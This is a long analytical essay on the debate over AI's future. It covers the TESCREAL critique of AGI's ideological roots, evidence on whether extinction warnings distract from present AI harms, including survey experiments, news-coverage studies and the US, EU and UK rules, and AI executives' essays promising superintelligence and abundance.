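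Later events fit the stronger version poorly. In 2017 Google researchers working on translation invented the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Translation is the kind of well-defined task that Gebru and Torres want AI researchers to work on. Microsoft had commercial reasons for funding OpenAI. According to press reports, their agreement defined AGI partly by whether the technology could earn $100 billion in profit. Liang Wenfeng, a Chinese hedge-fund manager who founded the AI company DeepSeek in 2023, has also named AGI as his aim, with no known tie to these movements. He may have adopted the goal from OpenAI, in which case the bundle had some indirect effect. But as a goal becomes widely shared, the beliefs of those who first promoted it explain less about why others pursue it.

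### Replies to the label

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan begins by conceding that many arguments in Silicon Valley rest on assumptions outsiders don't share: that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI is among the most important technologies, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread to the stars. Brennan compares this to American politics, where Republicans and Democrats agree about voting and free speech without noticing it. The term "TESCREAL" can help a newcomer see such assumptions.

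Brennan objects that Torres treats people who share premises as if they shared a creed. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite halt to AI research because he expects the technology to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cost lives that AI could have saved. Both count as TESCREALists, and Andreessen for a time had the word in his Twitter profile. Torres had anticipated this objection, and says that "doomers" and "accelerationists" want much the same future and differ mainly over the chance that AGI will kill everyone before that future arrives.

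Torres is right that the two camps share a picture of the future, but this weakens the causal claim. Beliefs that lead one man to demand a halt and another to demand more speed can explain why both care about AGI, but not, on their own, why anyone builds it. Altman's email suggests that he was also motivated by the conviction that nobody could stop AI and the wish to get there before Google.

David Wood, a British transhumanist who helped to develop early smartphones, objects that the label leads people to blame individuals for what others in the group do. In Mindplex's *Against Contractionism* he compares this to blaming all atheists for Stalin. He calls himself "a T but not an L", meaning a transhumanist but not a longtermist. He wants technology to improve the lives of people now living, and rejects the idea that the interests of vast numbers of unborn people could outweigh theirs. He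 also says that in his experience longtermist arguments do not guide daily decisions in Silicon Valley.

Gebru and Torres have a partial answer, because they acknowledge that many people who work on AGI do not hold these views. Their claim is about the people who set the goals and provide the money, so one dissenting transhumanist does not refute it, and Musk has called longtermism "a close match for my philosophy". But Torres's Truthdig article defines a "TESCREAList" at one point as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, and later as anyone "linked to more than one" of the seven outlooks. Wood, who also calls himself a singularitarian, is a TESCREAList under the loose definition and probably not under the strict one. A critic can then use the loose definition to count people as TESCREALists and the strict one to describe what they believe, which is Wood's complaint.

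The sociologist James Hughes, who directs the IEET, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, replied from the left in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. In 2025 they discussed the acronym's flaws and possible alternatives to "bourgeois futurism" in *Are we living in fast times?*, an episode of the left-wing podcast Bungacast. Hughes had been working on an alternative for years. In *EcoSocialism and the Technoprogressive Perspective* (2021), he recalled that he found the transhumanists of the 1990s exciting but inattentive to social justice, so he argued for a social-democratic version of transhumanism. In 2014 a dozen futurists wrote a declaration along these lines, placing themselves between "right-wing futurists and left-wing Luddites". IEET's *The Technoprogressive Agenda After Fascism* lists a universal basic income and the regulation of human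 genetic engineering among technoprogressive causes.

Hughes also notes that enthusiasm for technology was central to Marxism, and quotes Trotsky's hope that people would move mountains to suit their taste. Between the world wars, the scientists who imagined a transhuman future included the socialists J. D. Bernal and J. B. S. Haldane. Huxley, according to the anthropology blog CASTAC, was a socialist with a "quasi-eugenicist" utopia. Transhumanism therefore has socialist as well as eugenicist roots, and its turn to libertarianism needs another explanation.

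In a conversation published as *Left Transhumanism*, Hughes recalls that when Thiel's money began to reach the World Transhumanist Association, members started talking about seasteading, the plan to found new societies on platforms at sea. Hughes had wanted life-extending treatments that everyone could use, and seasteading sounded to him like unregulated medicine for people who could afford to leave. This is only one person's recollection, but it supports Gebru and Torres on the influence of rich donors better than any evidence about Huxley does, because it describes a change that came after the money arrived.

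### What ancestry can and cannot show

According to *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), some researchers in AI ethics think the bundle's influence undermines the moral and intellectual legitimacy of work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which builds on Gebru and Torres, argues that the humanity the bundle's adherents promise to liberate does not in practice include Black and marginalised people.

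The origins of an idea are evidence of people's present motives only if something carried the old motive forward. Legg and Altman stated their beliefs around the time they founded their companies. The link between Huxley's eugenics and the Extropians is weaker, consisting of the word "transhumanism" and a general wish to improve human beings, with a gap of three decades between them. Huxley also helped found the World Wildlife Fund in 1961, but nobody infers from this that conservationists support eugenics. Institutional ties can mislead too. Carrico is a critic of transhumanism, but a chart based only on affiliations would place him among the transhumanists because he was once an IEET fellow.

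An idea's origins are even weaker evidence of whether it is true. The eugenicist Francis Galton invented regression while studying heredity, and Karl Pearson, another eugenicist, developed the standard measure of correlation. Social scientists use both to detect racial discrimination. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the critics' genealogical method to their own writing, tracing their talk of millenarianism to twentieth-century arguments among Christian theologians. Even if that is right, it does not show whether a superintelligence would be dangerous.

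A genealogy can justify lowering confidence in a belief when it shows that people would have held the belief whether or not it was true. If Prisco expected uploading because he feared death, his confidence is no evidence that uploading will work, which is a reason to look for evidence from people who do not wish for it. This does not weaken Bostrom's argument about goals and resources, because he set it out in steps that readers can check and it does not depend on anyone wanting to become posthuman.

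Brennan thinks the real disagreement between Torres and the longtermists is about such facts, and that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". Ord's estimates partly support this. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in ten from AI and one in a thousand from climate change. If either catastrophe killed all eight billion people now alive, the expected toll would be 800 million for AI and 8 million for climate change. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, so it would take more than 1,300 years to kill 800 million. Anyone who accepts Ord's estimates has reason to put AI first, even without considering future generations.

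If the chance that AI kills everyone is one in a million, however, the expected number of deaths among people now alive falls to 8,000, about as many as malaria kills in five days. Then only someone who counts future people, of whom Bostrom thinks there could be 10<sup>58</sup>, would still put AI first. Brennan says that hardly anybody reasons from such tiny chances. Gebru remembers an acquaintance who did, after a conference of effective altruists more than ten years earlier. One recollection does not show that the reasoning was common. But the lower the estimate of danger, the more the case for putting AI first depends on longtermism, so a critic who thinks the danger is tiny has good reason to argue about longtermism as well.

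Gebru and Torres also make an objection to AGI that doesn't depend on history. They argue in their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted, that engineers can test a system built for a particular use, but nobody can properly test an undefined one for safety. In 2022 Meta offered its Galactica model as a tool that could summarise papers, solve mathematical problems and do much else. It withdrew the public demonstration after three days because users had got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense. Testers can check a general model for particular dangers, such as help with making weapons, but they can't list everything its users will try. By contrast, biologists could check the protein shapes predicted by AlphaFold, for which Hassabis won his Nobel Prize, against shapes they had measured in the laboratory.

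## Do predictions of distant danger distract from present harms? 2007 to 2025

Gebru and many other critics of the AI companies also object to warnings about superintelligence, arguing that talk of distant AI dangers takes attention and money away from the harms AI already does. Researchers have tested part of this distraction argument by experiment. Its philosophical version is older than the AI companies and began with nanotechnology, or engineering on the scale of atoms and molecules.

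### When an "if" becomes a "then"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, described a recurring argument in debates about human enhancement. It starts with a technology that might one day be possible and ends with a duty that applies now. His example was immortality. If people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder, and Nordmann thought that a legitimate question. A shortened version drops the "if" and holds that anyone who doubts that research can bring immortality is already complicit in murder, however remote the chance of success. This removes the need to show that anyone can conquer ageing. Nordmann quoted Aubrey de Grey, who devised the SENS programme against ageing, as seeing no difference between medicine and "defeating ageing", but Nordmann wrote the shortened version himself.

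Extrapolating a growth curve can turn an "if" into a prediction without any argument. Nordmann cited a workshop on brain–computer interfaces, devices that let paralysed people spell out words by concentrating. According to the workshop's minutes, patients could send 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, about five letters, in 2006, and might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that no trend leads from controlling a device by concentration to communicating thoughts. In 2023 teams at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, reported decoding 62 and 78 words a minute from two women who could no longer speak intelligibly, up to about half the pace of conversation. The forecast was too early but not far-fetched. Nordmann's distinction still held despite the progress he had doubted, because the implants read attempts to speak rather than thoughts.

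Nordmann was less fair to Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2006 that people should consider the possibility of intelligent machines within fifty years, since nobody could be sure they were impossible. Nordmann took this as inferring even odds from ignorance, and compared it to creationists' demand for absolute proof of evolution. But Bostrom only asked people to consider the possibility, which does not require even odds, and general-purpose AI systems arrived well within his fifty years.

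Nordmann objected to all such talk because "ethical concern is a scarce resource". In 2007 surgeons were already implanting electrodes that changed patients' movements and moods at the flick of a switch, while ethicists debated imaginary machines that would read minds. He contrasted this with global warming, where people first made sure the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it, and nobody was calling for an ethics of life under water.

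He made a large exception for visions that are used to justify research already receiving money. Critics may question these because they affect the present. By 2023 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were spending heavily to build AGI, so his rule allows critics to examine that aim. Under that rule, they would focus on why the companies want AGI and who agreed to it, rather than on what life under a superintelligence would be like.

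The philosopher Rebecca Roache, who had written about human enhancement with Bostrom, replied to Nordmann in 2008. She argued that if ethicists avoided speculative scenarios, science would develop without ethical guidance and some of the most important ethical projects would be ruled out. She called speculation a red herring, because ethicists should ask how much value is at stake, and even a very unlikely outcome can deserve preparation if it is terrible enough.

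Roache is right that a low probability is not a reason to ignore a danger. But her rule can't be applied without an estimate of the probability, and the writers Nordmann criticised had not given one. Without an estimate, the conclusion depends only on the size of the imagined loss, as it depended on the size of the imagined gain with Good's megakeynes. Armin Grunwald, who studies technology assessment, took a position between Roache's and Nordmann's. He accepted speculation about future technologies if writers made clear what kind of knowledge it rested on, but he considered it exploratory philosophy, not applied ethics.

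The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* applies Roache's side of the argument to AI. It argues that looking ahead is most worthwhile where progress is fast, products follow discoveries quickly, outcomes vary widely and people can still influence them. Its best example is discrimination by software. Researchers showed early that careless machine learning would treat minorities unfairly, and the essay credits their warnings with keeping the harm smaller than readers of that research might have feared. This effect is hard to check, since nobody can observe what would have happened without the warnings. But the example shows that people who study present harms have made predictions too. Gebru's best-known paper, on the dangers of large language models, came out in March 2021, twenty months before ChatGPT.

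### The two statements of 2023

In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter about the race to build such systems. The institute is a non-profit that tries to reduce extreme risks from technology, and the Musk Foundation was a major donor. The letter's signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not (reprinted in Daily Nous, *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, 2023). The institute said in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that the pause would not apply to all AI research or to systems already on the market.

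Critics were most concerned about the systems already on the market. Gebru and her three co-authors on the 2021 paper, which the letter had cited in its support, published a reply within days through her institute, DAIR (2023). They objected that the letter ignored exploited workers, the mass taking of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws that make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products put out. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, including artists, gig workers, migrants facing automated border controls, and workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems. One of the four, Margaret Mitchell, told Reuters that ignoring "active harms" was a privilege that some people did not have (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

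The reply overstates its case a little, because the letter did mention propaganda and job losses, though as future possibilities. The letter also called for liability for harm and for ways to mark synthetic media, which DAIR's writers had already proposed. DAIR's writers insisted that the race was not "a preordained path", which is Carrico's objection to destiny. That objection applies to Vinge but fits the letter's signatories badly, because anyone who calls for a moratorium assumes that people can decide not to build something.

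At the end of May 2023 the Center for AI Safety issued a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *Nature* responded with an editorial in June, and *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its advice to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Experts interviewed in 2022 for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had already worried that stories of superintelligence might distract the public from pressing issues.

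The complaint could mean that individuals worry less about present harms, that newspapers report them less, or that governments and funders do less about them. Each of these could be true without the others.

### Three survey experiments

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested how such narratives affect individuals. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants from the survey platform Prolific. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They balanced each sample by sex and political ideology and published their hypotheses beforehand.

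Participants in one group read five headlines with opening lines about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

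The table shows how many points the existential headlines moved the average rating, compared with reading nothing. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 10) | not asked | not asked | +0.31 |
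| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | not asked | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines somewhat increased people's worry about catastrophe, by about 7 per cent of the scale's width in the first study. On most measures they also slightly increased worry about immediate harms, though usually by too little to rule out chance. In every group of the third study, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

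The exception is the drop of 0.42 in the second study, which the distraction argument predicts. Taken alone, it would be statistically significant. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual 5 per cent threshold, chance alone would produce three or four apparent effects among them. After correction, the probability value was 0.051, just above the threshold. The third study used a larger sample and found a small rise instead. The drop was therefore probably due to chance, but because of it Hoes and Gilardi reported no "consistent" evidence of distraction, a weaker claim than no evidence at all.

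Reading five headlines once on a screen is also a mild treatment compared with months of news. A more serious limit is that participants rated each harm separately, so they could rate every harm highly. The scarcity Nordmann described appears only when people have to choose what to read about, campaign on or pay for. The first two studies also had people rank the outcomes and measured support for a petition, but the published article concentrates on the separate ratings.

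In the University of Zurich press release, Hoes claimed only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. A defender of the warnings went further in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong post, concluding from the experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) more carefully treats the result as evidence that individuals are not distracted, which leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation.

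In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 respondents and argued that threats to jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern more than extinction does. They work for advocacy groups and a campaign agency, so they had a practical interest in finding out which messages work. If they are right, there is reason to doubt that talk of extinction crowds out public concern about other harms.

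### News coverage and the argument's premises

Existential risk made up a small share of news coverage of AI's harms. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to sort the harms described in English-language news from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Of 16,312 articles that reported a negative effect of AI, 50.6 per cent covered risks to society such as lost jobs and political deception, 32.9 per cent covered legal matters such as privacy and discrimination, 7.2 per cent covered existential risks, and 1.9 per cent covered environmental damage.

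These shares count against the idea that doomsday stories took over the news, but they are rough. The model's labels matched those of human coders only moderately well. The researchers kept only six of their twelve categories. They dropped concentration of power, one of DAIR's main complaints, because the model handled it badly. The shares also cover the whole period, so they cannot show whether stories about discrimination became rarer in mid-2023, when extinction was in the headlines.

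Coverage differed somewhat with outlets' politics. Existential risks appeared in 9.1 per cent of articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8 per cent from left-leaning ones, while environmental damage appeared in 0.7 per cent and 2.4 per cent respectively. In the United States, according to *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), the two sides gave misinformation nearly equal coverage, at about a fifth of articles each. Right-leaning editors may have preferred extinction to carbon emissions as a topic, or they may already have cared less about emissions.

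Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) analyse the logic of the distraction argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. In their reconstruction, the argument's first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives who favour self-regulation dominate the debate, leads companies to frame discussion around the future, and turns legislators' attention toward future systems. The second premise is that if it has these effects, it distracts from present harms. They find the argument largely unsupported but allow that some distraction is possible.

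On investment, they point out that funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, and that the success of ChatGPT explains both the money and the alarm. This explains 2023 well but not 2015, when such warnings helped lead to the founding of OpenAI. The critics' argument still has a gap, however, because more investment need not mean less attention to harm.

On legislation, Swoboda and colleagues cite California governor Gavin Newsom, who in 2024 vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models and signed several on deepfakes and other fake content. This shows that lawmakers can handle both subjects in one session. But the reconstruction makes the critics' case harder to prove than it needs to be. Its first premise fails if any one of the four effects is missing, while a critic needs to show only one that does real damage.

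The second premise assumes that the amount of attention is fixed. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) gives a reason to doubt this by arguing that the political and social harms of existing AI can themselves make a catastrophe more likely. On that view, someone who fights misinformation is also working on existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues admit that the two aims sometimes diverge. A developer worried about bias might spend money on cleaning the training data, which a developer worried about losing control of a future system might consider a waste.

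Grant records are limited evidence on whether the warnings drew money away from work on present harms. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million over three years. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, it gave DAIR another $1.1 million over two years, which raised the yearly amount by about two-thirds. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for AI in the public interest. Funders had not abandoned this work, though nobody knows what they would have given without the warnings.

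Critics who make the distraction argument usually also think the danger is small. The argument depends on that belief, because a large danger would justify taking some attention away from other problems. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), for example, urges governments to deal with lost jobs, bias and concentrated computing power, on the ground that sixty years after Good's paper no machine had begun the cycle of self-improvement he predicted. Its evidence stops in 2025, and each sign that the cycle has started weakens the case for ignoring the danger.

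### What governments wrote down

The version of the argument about governments can be checked against official texts. The table compares three that followed the warnings of 2023.

| Text or body | On present uses | On more powerful systems | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | Action on bias in hiring, housing, benefits and criminal justice; guidance on monitoring workers | Developers report safety tests of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
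| EU AI Act, 2024 | Bans on social scoring and on emotion recognition at work; duties for AI used in hiring, credit and policing | Developers of the most capable general models assess and reduce "systemic" risks | In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the duties for high-risk uses |
| UK AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | Research on the effects of advanced AI on society | Tests for dangerous abilities and loss of control | In February 2025 it became the AI Security Institute and ministers took bias out of its focus |

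President Biden's order is the best evidence against the distraction argument. Its reporting threshold was about five times the estimated computing power behind GPT-4, so it was aimed at systems that did not yet exist. Its definition of a dangerous model included models that evade human control through deception. The order also directed the Labor Department to remind employers that they must pay AI-monitored workers for all hours worked, and the Justice Department to report on the use of AI in sentencing and policing.

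Trump ended both kinds of provision at once. His administration later kept a federal centre that tests models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but in its AI plan of July 2025 it told the government's standards agency to delete references to misinformation and diversity from its guidance on AI risk. Hostility to diversity policies explains these deletions better than the distraction argument does. Protections against present harms were cut more than protections against future ones, as that argument would predict, but the officials responsible also dismissed talk of extinction. Vice President J. D. Vance opened a speech in Paris in February 2025 by saying he had not come to talk about AI safety. Federal agencies also still had to assess AI that makes important decisions about people's rights.

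The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before the public alarm, and built it around existing uses such as software that sorts job applicants. Legislators later added duties for general models, presuming that the strictest apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. These duties took effect in August 2025. The rules for high-risk uses were due a year later, but the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It cited unfinished technical standards, while companies had complained about cost.

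The distraction argument has better support in the code of practice that explains how developers of general models can meet their duties. The first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that developers should assess. The final version, in July 2025, names four risks that every developer of the most capable models must address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It moves discrimination to the matters developers should consider when looking for further risks. The drafters had a legal reason, since the Act defines systemic risks as specific to highly capable models and a weak model can discriminate too, but the change still took a present harm off the main list and left loss of control on it.

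Britain is a clearer example. The government put £100 million into the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute, and in February 2024 it offered £10 million to help existing regulators prepare for AI. The comparison somewhat overstates the critics' case, because the regulators already had staff and budgets. When ministers renamed the institute a year later, they announced that it would focus on the most serious risks and not on bias or freedom of speech. They counted fraud and child sexual abuse among those risks, so the institute did not abandon present harms altogether. Discrimination by software also remained illegal under the Equality Act 2010, which other bodies enforce.

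People who warned of these dangers did not get everything they asked for in Britain either. In July 2024 the new Labour government announced that it would seek to put legal requirements on the developers of the most powerful AI models, but by the end of 2025 it had not introduced a bill.

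## Company leaders promise superintelligence and abundance, 2024 to early 2026

While governments were writing these rules, leaders of the largest AI companies began to publish their own predictions about the technology. Dale Carrico had argued that the ideas of superintelligence, very long life and complete abundance guide mainstream talk about technology, although respectable speakers would disown all three if anyone stated them plainly. Four essays published between September 2024 and July 2025 offer a test of that claim, because the men who wrote them controlled budgets of billions of dollars.

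### Four essays

Sam Altman of OpenAI posted "The Intelligence Age" on his personal site in September 2024. He thought superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days" (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*), but added that it might take longer. Two thousand days would end in March 2030 and five thousand in the middle of 2038. According to PC Gamer, he expected people to repair the climate, found a space colony and discover all of physics.

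Nine days later OpenAI announced that it had raised $6.6 billion. The talks had begun weeks before, so the essay did not bring about the investment, but in it Altman told the public much the same story that investors were hearing. In February 2025 the company used his phrase in its first television advertisement, during the Super Bowl, which about 127 million Americans watched. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing the Intelligence Age* that it wanted as many people as possible to share the moment.

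Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. Its subject is "powerful AI", a term he prefers to AGI. He uses it to mean a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

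In June 2025, Altman returned to the subject in *The Gentle Singularity*, declaring that humanity was already "past the event horizon", the boundary of a black hole from which nothing returns. Vernor Vinge had used "singularity" for a point beyond which forecasts fail. Altman kept the word but still forecast what would follow, describing a smooth curve on which "wonders become routine". Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who worries about AI risk, objected in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that Altman was persuading readers that everything would be fine when by default it would not.

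Meta published Mark Zuckerberg's note *Personal Superintelligence* on 30 July 2025. He promised everyone a superintelligence of their own, whereas rivals, he said, wanted to automate all valuable work and let people live on a dole.

| | Altman, September 2024 | Amodei, October 2024 | Altman, June 2025 | Zuckerberg, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine intelligence | Superintelligence possible in "a few thousand days" | Powerful AI perhaps as early as 2026 | Superintelligence "close"; AI with original insights in 2026, capable robots perhaps in 2027 | Superintelligence "now in sight"; the rest of the decade decisive |
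| Lifespan | No figure | About 150 years, within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI | No figure | No figure |
| Plenty | "Massive prosperity" | Growth of 20% a year in poor countries, as a "dream scenario" | Intelligence and energy "wildly abundant" in the 2030s | Abundance, but personal empowerment matters more |
| Hedges | It may take longer; there will be downsides | Everything in the essay "could very easily be wrong" | Alignment still unsolved; whole classes of jobs will go | Self-improvement "slow for now"; new safety concerns |
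| Who decides | Not specified | A coalition of democracies | Users, within bounds that society sets | Each user, while Meta chooses what to release |

All four essays contain two of Carrico's three goals, but only Amodei gave a figure for the third, long life. Altman was silent on long life but had an interest in it. MIT Technology Review reported in 2023 that he had put $180 million into Retro Biosciences, a start-up that aims to add ten healthy years to human life. In an interview that the security scholar Lindsay (2025) quotes in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke more freely, predicting "radical abundance", longer lifespans and travel to the stars.

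Amodei's essay also contains some of the embarrassment that Carrico expected. Amodei wrote that talk of uploaded minds and space travel puts most people off and makes the subject seem unreal. He said he had deliberately left uploading out, although he thought it "almost certainly possible in principle". Omitting a fringe goal he believes in for the sake of his readers is close to what Carrico described, except that Amodei told them he was doing it.

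A later post by Altman comes closest to Carrico's idea of superabundance, the hope that technology would spare people from bargaining over what they want. Altman had already warned in 2024 that without enough chips and energy, AI would become a resource that people fight wars over and mostly a tool for the rich, as Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) noted. In the September 2025 post, he suggested that ten gigawatts of computing might let AI cure cancer or tutor every student on earth, and that people would have to choose between the two if computing ran short. TechRadar's *Sam Altman’s vision for AI is huge* quotes his conclusion that "no one wants to make that choice, so let's go build."

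Altman also promised "intelligence too cheap to meter". The phrase comes from Lewis Strauss, who as chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission promised in 1954 that children would enjoy electricity too cheap to meter. Carrico had put that promise on his list of failures. Its failure doesn't show that Altman's promise will fail too, but his use of the phrase suggests that he expected readers to remember the ambition and forgive the result. He wrote that with abundant intelligence and energy people could in theory have anything else, and he mentioned the other condition, "good governance", only in parentheses, although it covers most of politics.

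### What Amodei thought intelligence could not do

Amodei fits the critique least well. He rejected the idea that a superior intelligence would transform the world in days, saying that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust", and he named five things that would hold it back. Cells and machines work at their own speed, so experiments take time. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where ingenious people have many theories but too few measurements. Some systems are chaotic, so even a far better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead. Human laws, habits and the duty not to harm people slow change, and physical laws set absolute limits.

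His forecast for medicine followed from these limits. He argued that a few discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drive most progress in biology, and that researchers often miss them for years. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool. He thought more and better researchers might make such discoveries ten times faster, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He was very sceptical of a hundredfold speed-up, because some experiments have to follow others.

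The argument for faster discovery is reasonable, but the argument for a 150-year lifespan is much weaker. Amodei called it "on trend" because life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 years in the twentieth century, although he acknowledged that this gain came mostly from preventing deaths in childhood. The next gain would have to come in old age. An average lifespan of 150 would require a 65-year-old to expect about 85 more years, nearly five times the 17.5 that American men of that age could expect in 2007. Amodei also cited drugs that lengthen rats' maximum lifespan by 25 to 50 per cent. If people who now live 80 years on average gained as much, they would live 100 to 120 years.

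His growth figures are also optimistic, though he called them a dream scenario. He wrote that growth of 20 per cent a year would bring sub-Saharan Africa, where output per person is about $2,000, to China's present level in five to ten years. With a constant population, output per person would reach about $12,400 after ten years, roughly China's level, but only about $5,000 after five. Africa's population grows by some 2.5 per cent a year, which would reduce the ten-year figure to about $9,700.

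The political scientist Henry Farrell, on his blog Programmable Mutter, compared Amodei to the magi of the Renaissance, whose engineering ended in a kind of magic. Amodei's list of five limits on what intelligence can do answers this only partly, because he expected intelligence to find ways around most of them in time. Readers who expect an intelligence explosion had the opposite objection and asked why AI would stay near the level of the best humans for a decade. Amodei replied in a footnote that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. Nick Bostrom had called this quantity recalcitrance, and nobody had measured it.

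### Who gets to choose

Amodei saw no strong reason to think that AI would favour democracy or peace by itself, so he proposed that a coalition of democracies secure the supply of chips, deny them to its adversaries and achieve military superiority, then share the benefits of AI with countries that joined it. He expected citizens of those democracies to demand access to new treatments. He called refusal of the technology an "opt-out problem", ruled out coercion, and hoped that better scientific understanding, perhaps with AI's help, would change people's minds. Carrico would have recognised the difficulty that citizens in this account can want the technology sooner or misunderstand it, but have little room to understand it and still refuse it.

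Altman wrote that society should set broad bounds on what users may do, and that the sooner it began discussing them the better, but he named no institution to hold that discussion. Zuckerberg left the choice to individuals. Individuals can decide what their own personal assistants should do, but this approach can't settle whether anyone should build a superintelligence, because one person's refusal doesn't stop others from building or using one.

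In *The Digital Tech Broligarchy’s Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, the literary scholars Boucher and McAvan examine the leaders' politics through the books they read. Hassabis has called the Culture novels of Iain M. Banks the best picture of life after AGI, and Amodei closed his essay with one of them, *The Player of Games*. Banks, a socialist, imagined a society of leisure and plenty governed by vastly superior machines. Boucher and McAvan think the novels give executives a ready-made picture of benevolent rule that leaves out democratic choice. They rightly caution that the fiction does not determine what the executives do. Amodei praised the Culture for values he identified with democracy and the rule of law, and a reader can admire a fictional society without wanting its form of government.

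### O'Sullivan's chain

Late in 2025 James O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, combined such complaints into a single argument in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, which called the talk of company leaders "politics masked as predictions". He argued that people hear that superintelligence is inevitable and close, and that a less careful rival may reach it first, which leaves no time to deliberate. Safety then seems to depend on the few people who understand the machine, who are also the ones building it. In his account, governments defer to them and oversight weakens.

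Amodei wrote that the basic development of AI and many of its benefits seemed "inevitable" because market forces drive them, although he thought people could still change the risks. Altman said that the takeoff had started, and Zuckerberg called the rest of the decade decisive. In January 2026, Amodei said that a country of geniuses in a datacentre might be the most serious threat to national security in a century (Fortune, 2026).

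O'Sullivan attributed the urgency to a predicted date that keeps moving. For decades, he argued, forecasters have placed human-level AI some five to twenty years away, which is near enough to justify spending and far enough off to postpone accountability. Amodei's dates did move a little. In October 2024 he thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026, and in January 2026 he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that it could be as little as one to two years away, or "considerably further out". But the predicted wait had also become much shorter. The researchers whom Vincent Müller and Bostrom surveyed around 2012 had put an even chance of human-level AI at 2040 to 2050. A forecast of one to two years also gives the public a date on which to hold the forecaster to account.

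The link about guardians fits only some speakers. Amodei criticised leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, and thought it dangerous to see companies as shaping the world alone. He was running an AI company when he wrote this, so his modesty did not reduce his influence. The link fits poorly for people outside the companies who warn of superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky asks governments to stop the work, which would leave the companies with nothing to guard. O'Sullivan himself suggested making developers prove that a system is safe before they release it and limiting the most dangerous research by international agreement, both of which Yudkowsky's allies also want.

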